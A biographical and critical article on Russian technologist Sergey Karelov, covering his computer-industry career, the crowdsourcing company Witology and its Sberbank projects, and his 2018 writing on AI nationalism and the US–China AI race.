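# Sergey Karelov: from computer-industry executive to independent technology analyst

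## Computing career before 2010: Interquadro, IBM, Silicon Graphics and consulting

Sergey Karelov (Russian: Сергей Карелов) is a Russian technologist who was an executive at computer companies before becoming an independent consultant in 2001. He co-founded the company Witology in 2010. He now writes about AI and technology in his Russian-language channel "Малоизвестное интересное" (roughly "little-known and interesting").

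Crowdsourcing and collective intelligence come up throughout his later work. Crowdsourcing means putting a task or question to a large group of people, usually online, and using what they contribute. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems by combining its members' knowledge and judgments.

### The company biography

Most public information about Karelov's early career comes from a short biography in a Witology company presentation. According to the biography, he has a PhD in engineering, worked on simulating nuclear reactors and ran departments of large computing centres. He then held top management posts at Interquadro, IBM and Silicon Graphics (SGI). He became an independent consultant in 2001, and from 2004 he chaired the council of LINEX, the League of Independent IT Experts.

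Witology wrote this about its co-founder in a document meant to present the company well. In such a text, "top manager" could mean the head of a national office or someone two levels below. Facts such as which companies he worked for are harder to exaggerate and easier for a former colleague to contradict, so they deserve more trust than the description of his rank.

The scientific part of Karelov's biography is the hardest to check. The degree is probably that of candidate of technical sciences, which Russians usually translate as PhD. *Experts*, the expert list of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, gives degrees for many people but not for Karelov. This is very weak evidence that he lacks one, since the list also gives only a job title for Yaroslav Kuzminov, rector of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow.

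Reactor simulation means calculating how a reactor will behave, which takes a lot of computer time. Soviet institutions kept their large shared machines in computing centres. A move from simulating reactors to running departments in computing centres is plausible, but the biography is the only source for either job.

### Interquadro

Interquadro was a Soviet joint venture, a company owned jointly by Soviet organisations and foreign firms. The Soviet side hoped to gain technology, management methods and hard currency, and the foreign side got into a market that was then mostly closed to it otherwise. Misha Krasnov ran another computer venture, between CAT Ltd and the American distributor Merisel. In Tech Monitor's *Intel rejects the need to create joint ventures*, he recalled that when the firm started, a joint venture was the only legal way to bring foreign money into the country.

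The Soviet register does list Interquadro, under the spelling "Interkvadro". The weekly *Ekonomicheskaya Gazeta* printed the register in instalments from October 1988, and a US government translation service put it into English as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *List of Joint Ventures Registered with USSR Ministry of Finance* (1989). Interkvadro is number 16, with a Moscow address and a registration date of 9 December 1987. It had four owners:

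- MAI, a Soviet institute, with 40%
- AIUS-Agroresursy, a Soviet research centre, with 35%
- Aniral Utech of France, with 20%
- Delta Trading of Italy, with 5%

The translators expanded "MAI" as "International Agrarian Institute", perhaps guessing from the agricultural name of the other Soviet partner. The initials much more often stand for the Moscow Aviation Institute, so the identity of the largest owner is uncertain.

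The venture's capital was 800,000 roubles, so the French stake was 160,000 roubles and the Italian one 40,000. It was registered to do research and design work for "application-oriented data processing complexes" (computer systems for particular uses), to service them, and to develop and export software.

Karelov's employer, Interquadro, was the first venture in the register whose main registered business was data processing and software. The fifteen ventures ahead of it made things like packaging, shoes, cranes and wood preservatives, or ran a hotel or an Indian restaurant. The nearest to computing was PRIS, which designed automated controls for oil refineries and chemical plants. At least eight more computing ventures followed Interquadro by July 1988. Interquadro was small, though far from the smallest of them. Dialog, which registered less than three weeks after it, had 15.35 million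 roubles in capital, about nineteen times as much, while some of the others had only 0.1 million.

In a short item, the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that Aniral Utec, a French manufacturer, had brought out a range of microcomputers with Motorola processors for the Soviet market. Interquadro, which the item described as "French-Italian-Soviet", was to supply technical support. Aniral Utec is evidently the Aniral in the register, so it is safe to treat Interkvadro and Interquadro as one company. Through its 20% stake, the French partner stood to gain local technical support for its machines.

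None of this documents Karelov's own part in the venture, but it does mean he can't have joined Interquadro before the end of 1987. If the biography lists his employers in order, he must have held all three executive posts in the roughly thirteen years between then and 2001.

### IBM and Silicon Graphics

IBM, the American company that had dominated the market for large computers, was also a major maker of personal computers by the late 1980s. According to The Moscow Times' *IBM May Assemble Computers in Russia*, IBM had been selling computers in the country since 1989, when it signed an agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev that opened the market to it.

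Setting up there was slow even for a company of that size. Krasnov argued that joint ventures were still the best way to do business in the USSR, and told Tech Monitor to ask IBM and Microsoft how long it took to come close to registering a wholly owned business. After the Soviet Union broke up, IBM was itself negotiating a joint venture with a Russian company, Kompyutertsentr, to assemble computers in Russia. The government had given preliminary approval, and IBM would have been the first Western manufacturer to do this. IBM's Moscow representative, Robert Dunwell, confirmed the talks to The Moscow Times but called any announcement premature.

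That was the business Karelov would have joined if his IBM post was in Russia in those years. His role there is unclear. Zonebourse's *Sergey Karelov*, a career summary on a French-language stock-market site, lists him at IBM as "Corporate Officer/Principal", with no dates. It uses the same label for his post at SGI. This looks like a category that the database applies to senior people in general, so it isn't good evidence that Karelov was an officer of the parent corporation. The summary agrees with Witology that he worked for both companies, but this may not be independent confirmation, since Zonebourse may well have taken its data from Witology's own publicity.

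SGI was a more specialised firm. James Clark, a Stanford professor, founded it in 1982 with seven graduate students and staff from the university, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Graphics*. Its first product, in 1984, was a graphics terminal built around the Geometry Engine, a processor designed to display graphics quickly. Its products eventually ranged from personal workstations to supercomputers. Industrial designers, medical and scientific companies and film studios bought them because ordinary computers of the time handled three-dimensional images badly.

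According to the company profile *SGI* on Encyclopedia.com, SGI had 1998 sales of $3.1 billion and a staff of 10,286, but cheaper competitors and poor production methods led to heavy losses in the late 1990s.

### When Karelov left SGI

The two accounts of Karelov's career conflict over 2001. According to Witology, he worked independently from that year, but Zonebourse lists 1 January 2001 as the start date of his post at SGI and gives no end date.

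Witology's version is much more likely to be right. Databases tend to show 1 January when someone has entered only a year, so the date probably means just "2001". The year he left SGI could easily have been entered as his start date. Both sources would then be describing his departure, which would fully explain the conflict. This is a guess, but it requires only one data-entry mistake.

The missing end date evidently means that Zonebourse's database has no date, so it doesn't support the other reading. Zonebourse also leaves the end dates of Karelov's two Witology roles blank, although it states at the top of its page that he no longer holds any post.

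The Zonebourse page has another oddity that makes it weaker evidence. It lists a post of "President" that ended on 14 February 2011, directly under IBM but in a row with no company name. It also dates Karelov's start at Witology to 7 April 2010. If the row refers to IBM, he was a president there for ten months while also serving as founder and chief technology officer of Witology, a Moscow start-up. More likely, the row refers to another organisation or is wrong.

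Karelov or his colleagues supplied Witology's biography of him, which is mainly a reason to doubt how it describes his seniority. He would know what year he left SGI, and he had little to gain from changing it. He probably worked there in the 1990s and left in 2001 or shortly before.

### Consulting and LINEX

Karelov's consulting years, from 2001 to the founding of Witology in 2010, are the least documented part of his career. Witology's biography names no clients but calls him independent, which in this trade normally means that a consultant is not tied to one manufacturer. This was a change from his years at companies that sold or supported their own machines.

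The LINEX post is the only dated event in these years. Witology lists him as chairman of the league's council from 2004. RIAC calls him "Chairman of Board of League of Independent Experts", without the "IT". This is almost certainly the same body, since the Russian word *sovet* can be translated as either "council" or "board". RIAC is a second source for the title, but perhaps not an independent one, because think tanks commonly take such descriptions from the experts themselves.

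The league's name suggests an association of specialists who, like Karelov, advised on information technology without working for a supplier. Neither the name nor his title shows how many members it had, or whether chairing it was a serious job or an honorary one. RIAC lists the chairmanship alongside his position as founder and chief technology officer of Witology, so he was apparently still using the title after Witology started in 2010.

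## Witology, 2010 onwards: the company, its method and its results

### Founders, investors and software

Karelov co-founded Witology with the sociologist Alexander Oslon in April 2010, according to Zonebourse. The company ran crowdsourcing projects for large organisations. A client brought a problem, and Witology gathered people on a website to propose, criticise and rank solutions.

Karelov's daily work as chief technology officer is poorly documented, but his job covered the company's biggest technical decision, which was to stop renting American software and have its own built. Witology first used Spigit, an American crowdsourcing platform that it bought as a service, for a pilot project for the Russian education ministry. Spigit's capacity soon proved too limited, according to EWDN's *Russian oligarch invests in Russian crowdsourcing platform*. Witology then hired Auriga, a software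 outsourcing company with Russian roots and American headquarters, to build a replacement. By the time of EWDN's report, the technology had already taken tens of man-years of work.

Sputnik Group and ONEXIM Group, which belonged to the billionaire Mikhail Prokhorov, agreed to invest $5 million in Witology. The report calls Prokhorov the owner of the New Jersey Nets, a basketball team that he bought in 2010 and that moved to Brooklyn in 2012, so the deal was made between those years. It was probably made before autumn 2011, because the report doesn't mention Witology's large Sberbank project from that time.

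ONEXIM was to hold 41% and Sputnik 8.94%. Karelov and Oslon kept 50.06%, partly in return for intellectual property they contributed. If the investors' $5 million all went into new shares, their combined 49.94% stake valued the company at about $10 million including the cash, or about $5 million without it. If both investors paid the same price per share, ONEXIM paid about $4.1 million and Sputnik about $0.9 million. The founders had a majority only if they voted together, and their combined stake was just 0.06 of a percentage point above half. How they divided it is unknown.

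In an investment announcement at the time, Karelov argued that crowdsourcing could solve problems people had thought unsolvable, a claim best read as a sales pitch. He also described Witology's clients there as Russian companies with staffs ranging from tens to thousands of people. The clients that researchers later named were all at the large end of that range: Sberbank, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the Moscow United Energy Company and the prefecture of Zelenograd, a district of Moscow.

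### How a project worked

Witology had its own word, "syntellect", for the collective intelligence that arises among people working together on its platform. In practice this meant a long series of filters. The clearest description is by Ignatov, Kaminskaya and colleagues, in *Recommender system for crowdsourcing platform Witology*, a 2014 conference paper by researchers mostly at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow. A standard project went like this:

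1. The client set the objectives, and would-be participants took an online survey with questions about the subject.
2. Each participant wrote down ideas alone, without seeing anyone else's. Nobody could criticise yet.
3. Participants picked out ideas that resembled each other. Analysts used these choices to group the ideas and filter them.
4. Participants wrote "counter-ideas", which set out what an idea lacked and how to improve it. An author could invite useful critics to join a team.
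5. Everyone voted on every remaining idea, with whole-number marks from −3 to 3. Each idea got one mark for whether the voter agreed with it and another for how well its author had argued it.
6. Authors and their teams improved the ideas that survived.
7. An "idea market" opened. Participants received an internal currency, the "wito", and traded in ideas as if they were shares. The ideas with the highest prices won.
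8. After a last round of improvements, the most reputable participants reviewed the remaining 10 to 15 ideas for efficiency, originality, performance and return on investment. They nominated three to five as the best.

The team that ran each project included a project manager, a methodologist, analysts, and facilitators who guided the participants' work. Hiding the ideas at the second step is the main difference from ordinary brainstorming, where the first or loudest speaker can set the direction for everyone else.

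The platform calculated ten ratings for each person, among them "Judge", "Commenter", "Influence" and "Reputation", and six for each text. The two sets of ratings affected each other. Participants' reputations depended on what they did in the early stages and how others marked it. Only people with a positive reputation could trade in the idea market, and only those with a high reputation counted as experts and took part in the final review, which chose the winning ideas.

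This is a sensible way to find competent people in a crowd of strangers. It can also go wrong, since someone who was popular early for bad reasons would keep that advantage to the end. The company could have tested for this by comparing its results with the assessments of outside judges.

### The Sberbank project of 2011

Witology's best-known project was for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. In the autumn of 2011 the bank asked the public to discuss what Sberbank and Russia would look like in ten years. Three weeks after its launch, the project had 40,000 registered users and 7,000 comments and proposals, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Looks to Crowdsourcing to Generate New Ideas*. Viktor Orlovsky, a vice president of the bank, said most of the users were not Sberbank staff. The bank had set aside up to $1 million for crowdsourcing-related projects.

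Orlovsky picked out two early suggestions: a social network to help older people with their finances, and a secure service for storing personal data online. The second would have drawn on customers' existing trust in the bank.

Witology handled only the last and narrowest stage of the project. *Краудсорсинг как инструмент мобилизации интеллектуальных ресурсов* (roughly "Crowdsourcing as a tool for mobilising intellectual resources"; Dolzhenko and Bakalenko, 2016) describes a funnel of three websites. The public started on Professionals.ru, a professional social network. Those who registered moved on to WikiVote!, another Russian crowdsourcing platform, where they chose the most interesting ideas and the most competent participants. After repeated tests, the best qualified went on to Witology.

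| Platform | Participants | Comments | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals.ru | 103,000 | 16,000 | 2,679 |
| WikiVote! | 1,525 | 9,812 | 3,029 |
| Witology | 450 | over 10,000 | 1,582 |

Witology reported that in October and November 2011, 511 experts, chosen from more than 5,000 active members, produced 1,581 ideas, 12,820 comments and 68,752 assessments. The process ended with 15 ideas, about 1% of the total. On average, each expert contributed three ideas, 25 comments and 135 assessments. Each idea received at most 43 assessments on average, so most experts did not assess most of the ideas.

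Witology agrees almost exactly with Dolzhenko and Bakalenko on the number of ideas and on the 15 selected, but not on the number of experts. The simplest explanation is that Witology admitted 511 people and 450 of them joined the discussions. The company's figure of "more than 5,000 active members" is harder to reconcile with the 1,525 people on WikiVote!, unless the company was counting active users across all the sites.

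The totals for the whole project are less reliable. Dolzhenko and Bakalenko give 106,520 participants in one place and over 120,000 in another. They put the total work at 43,000 person-days and later at more than 46,000 person-hours. Assuming an eight-hour day, the first figure is over seven times the second. They also report more than 18,000 comments overall, although the counts for the three sites add up to about 36,000. At least some of their figures come from the company. They cite Witology's website for the claim that 19 million people had expressed interest in the project. The few hundred people who reached the final stage are a much better guide to who did the work on Witology's platform.

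Many participants hoped for a job. In a survey on Professionals.ru in October 2011, 36% said a main reason for taking part was priority in hiring at Sberbank, 34% a study grant and 27% a gift. The bank had advertised the chance of a job as a prize, along with iPads, grants for study abroad and breakfast with its head, German Gref. Most of the careers they hoped for never came about. One of the organisers told Dolzhenko and Bakalenko that this aggravated a "problem of winners", in which the most successful participants became sharply disillusioned once nobody needed their work.

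It is unclear whether Sberbank put any of the 15 ideas into practice. But the bank kept using the method, and in 2012 it launched several narrower projects with customers.

### Two studies of the people on the platform

HSE and Witology had a joint research group, which gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of the company's data. Bezzubtseva and Ignatov (2013), in *A Typology of Collaboration Platform Users*, took one project with 519 registered users, removed the administrators and moderators, and counted how many ideas, comments and marks each of the other 504 had contributed. They set aside the 248 people who had done nothing at all. For the remaining 256 they used k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts cases into groups with similar numbers, and then adjusted the groups by hand. They ended up with six types:

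- 4 "celebrities" (1%), who led in everything
- 21 "debators" (4%), who commented and evaluated actively
- 20 "creators" (4%), who mainly produced ideas
- 34 "critics" (7%), who gave marks but stayed out of discussions
- 177 "tourists" (35%), who rarely tried to take part
- 248 "inactives" (49%)

The four celebrities and some of the debaters either won or proposed winning ideas. Bezzubtseva and Ignatov compare their result with the "90–9–1" rule for online communities, by which 90% of members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% do most of the work. Their split is 84%, 11% and 5%, so the most active group is five times as large as the rule predicts. The fit is loose, but there is still a small core and a large passive majority.

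The researchers had to adjust the groups by hand because participants gave far more marks than they proposed ideas, and the clustering had put some prolific inventors in the same group as people who did almost nothing. The boundaries between types are partly the researchers' judgment, but the count of 248 inactive people doesn't depend on them. Bezzubtseva worked at Witology as well as HSE, but a company has no reason to invent a finding that half its participants did nothing. The study covers a single project, and the researchers did not expect the six types to suit other crowdsourcing communities.

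This may well have been the 2011 Sberbank project, since its 519 users are close to that project's 511 experts. If so, about half of the people who had passed all the tests never contributed, and the figure of 450 experts in the discussions is too high.

Participation was even more uneven in "No Queues!", a project that Witology ran for Sberbank from 3 September to 23 October 2012 to find ways to shorten the queues in its branches. Of the 5,946 people registered, only about 200 were more or less active. They produced 880 reasons for the queues and 1,137 ideas for getting rid of them. Ignatov and colleagues attributed the inactivity partly to workload. Participants had 172 ideas to mark at the voting stage, and most marked either nearly all of them or fewer than ten.

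Their remedy was a recommender, a program that would show each person a short list of ideas. It adds up the marks one participant gave another's posts and comments before the vote, and drops the minus sign if the total is negative. Marks of +3, +2 and +3 give a score of 8, as do −3, −2 and −3, while +3 and −3 cancel out to 0. The program then recommends the ideas of the participants with the highest scores, on the theory that strong feelings about a person's comments predict an interest in that person's ideas.

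When the program recommended 20 ideas, the person went on to mark about 65% of them at best. This is less impressive than it sounds because any list would have scored close to 100% for people who marked nearly everything. Voting was also compulsory, so a mark is poor evidence of interest.

A second program recommended "antagonists", people whose votes on ideas had been most opposed to the user's. It was meant to get participants to criticise the ideas of people they really disagreed with, because they otherwise tended to pick authors they had already argued with. The best version first looked for groups of people who had voted on many of the same ideas, then counted how often two members had given marks of opposite sign. When the lists were short, almost half the people it suggested were ones whose ideas the user had criticised.

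Ignatov and colleagues point out that a low score wouldn't necessarily be bad, since the purpose was to change whom people criticised. A more basic difficulty is that the program worked from the votes on ideas, which in "No Queues!" came after the criticism stage. It could not have run live in that project without a different order of stages or other data.

In an earlier paper, *Система анализа данных коллаборативных платформ CROWDM* (a system for analysing data from collaborative platforms), some of the same researchers, Ignatov, Kaminskaya and colleagues, studied a discussion of Sberbank's services for private clients, looking only at ideas that had almost reached the end of the project. One of these, for very small loans, had involved only two people, including anyone who had just commented on it or rated it. One case proves little, but it suggests that an idea could get a long way through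 the filters without a crowd looking at it.

### Critics and replies

Sberbank celebrated its 170th anniversary on 12 November 2011 with a conference on crowdsourcing, which Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, attended. The economist Nouriel Roubini warned there that a totalitarian regime in control of the media could use crowdsourcing to bypass representative democracy. Jeff Howe, the American journalist who coined the word, conceded that it had always covered "dark forces" too, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Tries New Dance at 170th Fete*. Roubini's warning about politics is serious, but it has little bearing on a bank's use of crowdsourcing to shorten queues.

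Gref defended the method by saying that it had saved Sberbank up to 700 million roubles ($23 million) in 2010. Witology's project took place a year later, so none of that saving can be credited to it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the bank's internal estimates, by which its staff suggestion scheme alone saved 27.4 billion roubles in 2010, about 39 times as much. With so large a gap, neither figure is good evidence of what the bank saved.

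The most detailed objection to how such platforms work came from the HSE researcher Alexandra Moskovskaya. Moskovskaya (2016), in *Электронные «фабрики знаний» и микросреда инноваций* ("Electronic 'knowledge factories' and the micro-environment of innovation"), started from tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience but have not written down. Her example is a machine with an unusual fault. Neither the technician nor the worker who called for help knows the answer, so they swap stories about past breakdowns until they can piece together a solution. This works because both are looking at the same machine, have the same goal and can tell at once whether the other has understood.

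Online discussion loses most of that, in her view. People write short texts at different times, join and leave, and often have no experience of the case. The platform's managers have to supply the unity that a shared job would otherwise provide, so outside control grows where creative work needs freedom. On platforms where customers help to develop products, she argues, most participants perform simple operations such as choosing between options and learn little, while the management gains the knowledge. She accepts that such platforms save companies money but disputes the claim that they develop knowledge.

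Moskovskaya's argument is about online platforms in general, and Witology's method answers part of it. Participants had to write full ideas of their own, and the teams that formed around the better ones developed them together over several stages. The use of facilitators is harder to square with her argument. Dolzhenko and Bakalenko want more of them, and describe their job as keeping to the rules, bringing the group together and cutting off negative or provocative moods. That may well be necessary, since even Howe thinks crowds organise themselves badly, but it is very close to the outside control that Moskovskaya objects to. The method also depends on writing, and a cashier who knows from experience why a queue stalls, but has never put it into words, would probably still get more across by showing a colleague.

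Nestik (2014), in *Crowdsourcing as a Model of Knowledge Management*, makes a related argument that limits in people's thinking and motivation make crowdsourcing less effective as collective intelligence. The point about motivation fits Witology's data well, since so many participants did nothing.

Dolzhenko and Bakalenko are the method's most thorough defenders. They believe a few hundred well-chosen professionals can deal with almost any narrow organisational problem, whereas Howe thought an effective project needed at least 5,000 participants. This is a good argument for Witology's selection of experts, and it makes the huge totals from the first stage of the Sberbank project seem irrelevant. They also criticise some of the bank's practices. They would drop material rewards, which attract people who want prizes, and compulsory activity targets for staff, which turn participation into a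 routine.

### What became of Witology

After Sberbank's public projects, its managers concluded that crowdsourcing on a national scale cost too much and that the results were hard to predict, so they decided to concentrate on the bank's more than 230,000 employees. By December 2015 its internal platform had 87,900 registered users and had hosted more than 120 projects with staff and 10 with customers. The change didn't necessarily end Witology's work there, because the bank's standard procedure still allowed an outside company to supply facilitators and basic software. But it must have been bad news for Witology, whose best-known projects were for Sberbank.

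Witology was still working with HSE on the recommender after the 2012 project. Ignatov, Kaminskaya and colleagues write in *FCA-Based Recommender Models and Data Analysis for Crowdsourcing Platform Witology* that a joint team from the two organisations developed it. The last clear trace of the company is from 2016, when Dolzhenko and Bakalenko named it as a provider that medium-sized businesses could hire, though they mentioned that cheaper alternatives existed. It is unknown whether Witology later closed, was sold or stopped taking on projects, or what ONEXIM and Sputnik got back for their $5 million.

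The date of Karelov's departure is also unknown. He had evidently left by the time his Zonebourse entry was last updated, but he could have left at any point after the company's early years.

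## Independent commentary on AI and technology

It is unclear when or why Karelov began writing for the public, but he was using the name "Малоизвестное интересное" by the autumn of 2018. In a chapter from that year, he cited his own post on the blogging platform Medium, whose title translates as "Stanisław Lem's prediction about the collective intelligence of a swarm of robots has come true" (Lem was a Polish science fiction writer). According to its subtitle, the blog offered stories, analysis and summaries "at the intersection of science, technology, business and society".

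He also wrote on Yandex Zen, a Russian blogging platform, at the address "the_world_is_not_easy". The Telegram channel "theworldisnoteasy" is very probably his too, since its address is almost identical. The size of his audience is unclear.

### Writing for RIAC

The 2018 chapter appeared in a RIAC working paper on the international and social consequences of AI. The 60-page booklet has five authors, and RIAC printed 350 copies and put the text online. Karelov's chapter is the longest, at 20 pages with 64 footnotes. RIAC says the opinions are the authors' own.

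The booklet's author note lists his titles at Witology and LINEX. RIAC's online expert list still gave nearly the same titles in 2026, but RIAC probably has not updated the entry, so it is poor evidence that he still holds either post. The note suggests that he was using the Witology title in 2018, two years after the last clear sign that the company was doing business.

The booklet gives academic degrees for two of its five authors, but not for Karelov. One of the two, Anton Kolonin, has the degree that Karelov probably holds if Witology's biography is right. This omission is slightly stronger evidence against Karelov having the degree than the gap in the expert list, though he may simply not have mentioned it.

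Karelov also calls the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee "my former colleague at Silicon Graphics". Lee left SGI in 1998 to set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. If they worked at SGI at the same time, Karelov had joined by 1998, which fits Witology's account of his career and contradicts Zonebourse's start date of 2001.

### AI nationalism and AI nationalisation

Karelov (2018), in *ИИ-национализм и ИИ-национализация* ("AI nationalism and AI nationalisation"), argued that 2018 was a turning point in how governments saw AI. Until then, public debate had been about lost jobs, the legal and ethical problems of self-driving cars, cybersecurity and a possible revolt of the machines. He thought two trends had begun to push these worries into the background:

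- **AI nationalism**: a country's AI strategy puts its own economic and military interests first, in place of international cooperation, open platforms and the free movement of talent.
- **AI nationalisation**: the state and private companies combine their resources to gain an advantage over other countries, in place of the usual separation between government and business.

He took the first term from an essay the British investor Ian Hogarth had published that June. The chapter shows what Karelov thought four years before ChatGPT, and he may well have changed his mind since.

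His main evidence was the national AI strategies that governments had begun to publish. The number of countries with one had more than tripled since 2017. Karelov said he had studied more than 20 of them and found both trends in every one.

His own examples don't support "every one". He names only five countries that had announced some form of AI nationalism: China, the United States, India, the United Kingdom and France. The British case is doubtful, because he says Britain hoped to join American military programmes, which sounds more like an alliance than nationalism. He also describes Japan's strategy, whose priorities were productivity, health and mobility.

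One of the two causes Karelov gave for AI nationalism was very high expectations. AI could be useful in almost every industry, as electricity had been, and armies hoped for breakthroughs as important as stealth aircraft. Some officers thought AI might let their side get around nuclear deterrence by acting faster than the enemy. Karelov noted that these were hopes and that nobody had proved the last one possible. The point about expectations is the strongest part of his argument, because it only requires governments to believe in AI's power. He added that after a certain point the race would sustain itself even if AI progressed more slowly than expected.

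The other cause was "technological entanglement", a term he took from a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It means that companies from rival countries become so interconnected in developing a technology with both civilian and military uses that no country can keep it to itself. American AI depended on private companies, some of which had laboratories in China and employed thousands of Chinese specialists. Chinese investors owned large stakes in promising Silicon Valley companies, and thousands of Chinese students attended top American universities.

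Karelov expected governments to start cutting these links, possibly by restricting exports of AI technology, patent transfers, open publication of research, mergers, investment and the movement of skilled people. He was right about exports. In October 2022, the United States imposed broad restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

### How the race might end

Karelov thought AI might stop globalisation altogether and lead to "global balkanisation", with most developed countries copying China's combination of state and business. An arms race between the leading countries would then drive the development of AI. He saw two ways for it to end:

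- A great war would leave the survivors to fight the next one with sticks and stones.
- The race would speed up AI until it produced "strong" AI, which can do at least what an adult human mind can. Strong AI would then get rid of both sides, like the forester in a Russian joke who finds two enemies fighting in his forest.

He considered war much more likely but did not rule out the second ending.

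He gave no reasons for these odds, and he considered only two endings, which is too few. The Cold War arms race ended in neither way. Elsewhere in the chapter he reported that many experts expected China to win within ten years, which would be a third ending. A treaty or a long stalemate is also possible.

The booklet's introduction describes fears of an AI apocalypse as groundless, though it raises the same concern as Karelov about an arms race. Dmitry Sheftelovich, a specialist in autonomous systems, wrote that strong AI was an unsolved problem and that even simulating enough brain cells might not reproduce how a brain works. His chapter doesn't rule out Karelov's second ending, but it explains why that ending seemed remote in 2018.

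Kolonin proposed an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with checks on compliance. He also wanted more open-source AI and independent audits of algorithms. All of this would require the kind of cooperation that Karelov thought was ending. The introduction is closer to Karelov's view, since it describes the temptation of new weapons as too great for countries to take humanitarian concerns seriously.

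### The United States and China

Karelov wrote that the two leaders were neck and neck. He also printed an estimate that put China well behind, based on a method from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It averages each country's scores in four areas, most of them shares of a world total:

| Area | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
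| Commercial AI | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

He preferred reports by and for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Those reports found rough parity in AI, and he preferred them because the commission's experts had considered China's military plans, while the Oxford study was civilian. China gave autonomous weapons top priority and wanted to skip whole stages of development. It was also interested in "trump card" weapons, which strike a stronger enemy where it is most vulnerable. One of his examples was a swarm of tiny drones that disables an aircraft carrier.

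Karelov's reason for setting aside the Oxford index is weak, although the index is crude. He reproduced the commission's ranking, and the note under it lists criteria such as the number of companies, market share, research funding, patents and publications, which are also mostly civilian measures. The military factors he added describe what China intended to do, which is poor evidence of what it had already achieved.

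Karelov based his case for an eventual Chinese victory on data. He quoted Lee's view that AI had only one fundamental innovation, deep learning, and that everything since had adapted it to particular uses. Deep learning needs as much data as possible, so Karelov concluded that whoever had more data had probably already won. He said China had collected four times as much as the United States.

He cited no source for that ratio. The chapter's only figures on data are the numbers of mobile phone users, 1.4 billion in China and 417 million in the United States, a ratio of about 3.4. The number of phone users is a very rough measure of useful data. The language models that later dominated AI were trained largely on public text, so China's huge number of phone users helped it less than he expected. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, although the best Chinese ones were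 only some months behind.

Karelov read too much into at least one other source. He quoted a senior Pentagon figure who said the first nation to use an electromagnetic pulse weapon against enemy control systems would change the face of war. Karelov said the remark was about combining such weapons with AI, but the quotation doesn't mention AI.

Much of Karelov's evidence on China came from American officials and defence analysts. His list of unfair Chinese practices, from cyber-espionage to forced technology transfers, came from a White House trade office. Some of the list may well be accurate, but the office was then arguing for a tougher policy.

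### "AI colonies" and Russia

Karelov considered every country except the two leaders an outsider in the AI race. Germany, France, India and South Korea were far ahead of poor countries, but he thought they would all become "AI colonies". The new empires would take data from them to train AI, as the old empires had taken gold and silver, and the colonies could only hope for financial help and a civilising spirit in return.

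Karelov's colonial comparison is hard to reconcile with his section on AI nationalism, where he said that five countries, including India, Britain and France, had some reason to consider themselves pioneers who could protect an early lead. A few pages later, he described three of the five as future colonies. The comparison also depends on data deciding who wins. If computing power matters as much, a country can keep all its data at home and still depend on foreign AI.

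He made a partial exception for Russia, which he called a "special outsider". He based this on a *Foreign Policy* article by Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, about how countries behind in AI might overtake the leaders in its military uses. According to Karelov, Horowitz named Russia as a potential competitor for the lead. Karelov himself added Russia's habit of answering stronger rivals with unexpected means and what was left of Soviet science as reasons. He thought these could matter where AI was combined with hypersonic weapons, electronic jamming or quantum computing.

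He described the Russian case as less clear-cut than the others and wanted experts to study it separately. That caution was sensible, because he named no Russian AI system, company or budget that would support a more hopeful view.

Kiselev's (2026) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, is much bleaker. It begins with the harm that follows when a small circle of people holds political power, whereas Karelov had treated a state's power over companies and scientists as an advantage in the race. Both views can be partly right, since a government can force scientists to work on weapons and still be bad at choosing which projects to fund. Karelov's exception for Russia was also mainly about military technology, where a country can be dangerous without leading in AI generally.

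### Companies, scientists and the military

Karelov gave Google as his example of resistance to AI nationalisation. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military programme that used deep learning to classify images from drones. About 4,000 of its 85,000 employees had signed a petition against the work.

Within days, Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security replied in *Nature* that taking part was the ethical choice, because the armed forces would adopt AI anyway and needed talented researchers to help them use it ethically. Karelov also quoted Sandro Gaycken, whom he described as a senior NATO adviser, as saying that the CIA should make Silicon Valley's "naive hippies" understand the threat. Gaycken thought authoritarian states had an advantage because they could force their best scientists to work for the military.

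Karelov got part of the sequence wrong. He wrote that others in the industry came to Google's aid, first with a July pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and then with an August letter to the United Nations from 116 AI figures. According to his own footnotes, the letter dates from August 2017, almost a year before the pledge and well before Google's announcement, so it can't have been a response to the dispute.

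Karelov found it hard to imagine start-ups in the United States working for AI giants, the giants working for the military, and specialists working wherever the military sent them, which he compared to the *sharashkas*, the prison laboratories of Stalin's time. But he said the Soviet Union had once worked this way and China still did. In his view, whether the United States did the same would depend only on the level of threat its leaders perceived, because any democracy ends when the state declares a high threat to national security.

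This goes much too far. Democracies have fought major wars and kept their elections and courts, and his evidence for compulsion in the West consists mostly of one adviser's remarks to a magazine. He was closer to the truth about where the companies were heading. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, but no government had forced it to. Contracts and a change of opinion inside the industry can bring companies into military work without anything like a *sharashka*.

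### Status and social networks

On 28 June 2021, Karelov published a post on Yandex Zen about how technology changes people and their standing with one another. Its title translates as "On big changes in societies, states and individuals". *Cognitive Dimension of Security* (Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh, 2022), an article that first appeared in Russian in 2021, cites the post. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh both work at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university.

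According to one account, Karelov claims that social status online now depends on likes and followers rather than money and power. The pandemic made this more important by moving much more of daily life online. The same account argues that followers reward radical positions, so any discussion splits into two hostile camps.

They base this on a Cambridge and New York University study of 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts. It found that attacks on political opponents were much more likely to be shared than plain expressions of emotion or moral indignation. The study is good evidence that hostility spreads, but it doesn't test whether people judge one another by their followers.

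Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh also weaken the claim they take from Karelov, that likes have replaced money and power. They write that a large following converts easily into money, influence and power. If so, money and power have kept their value and an online following is a new way to get them, which is more believable than the original claim.

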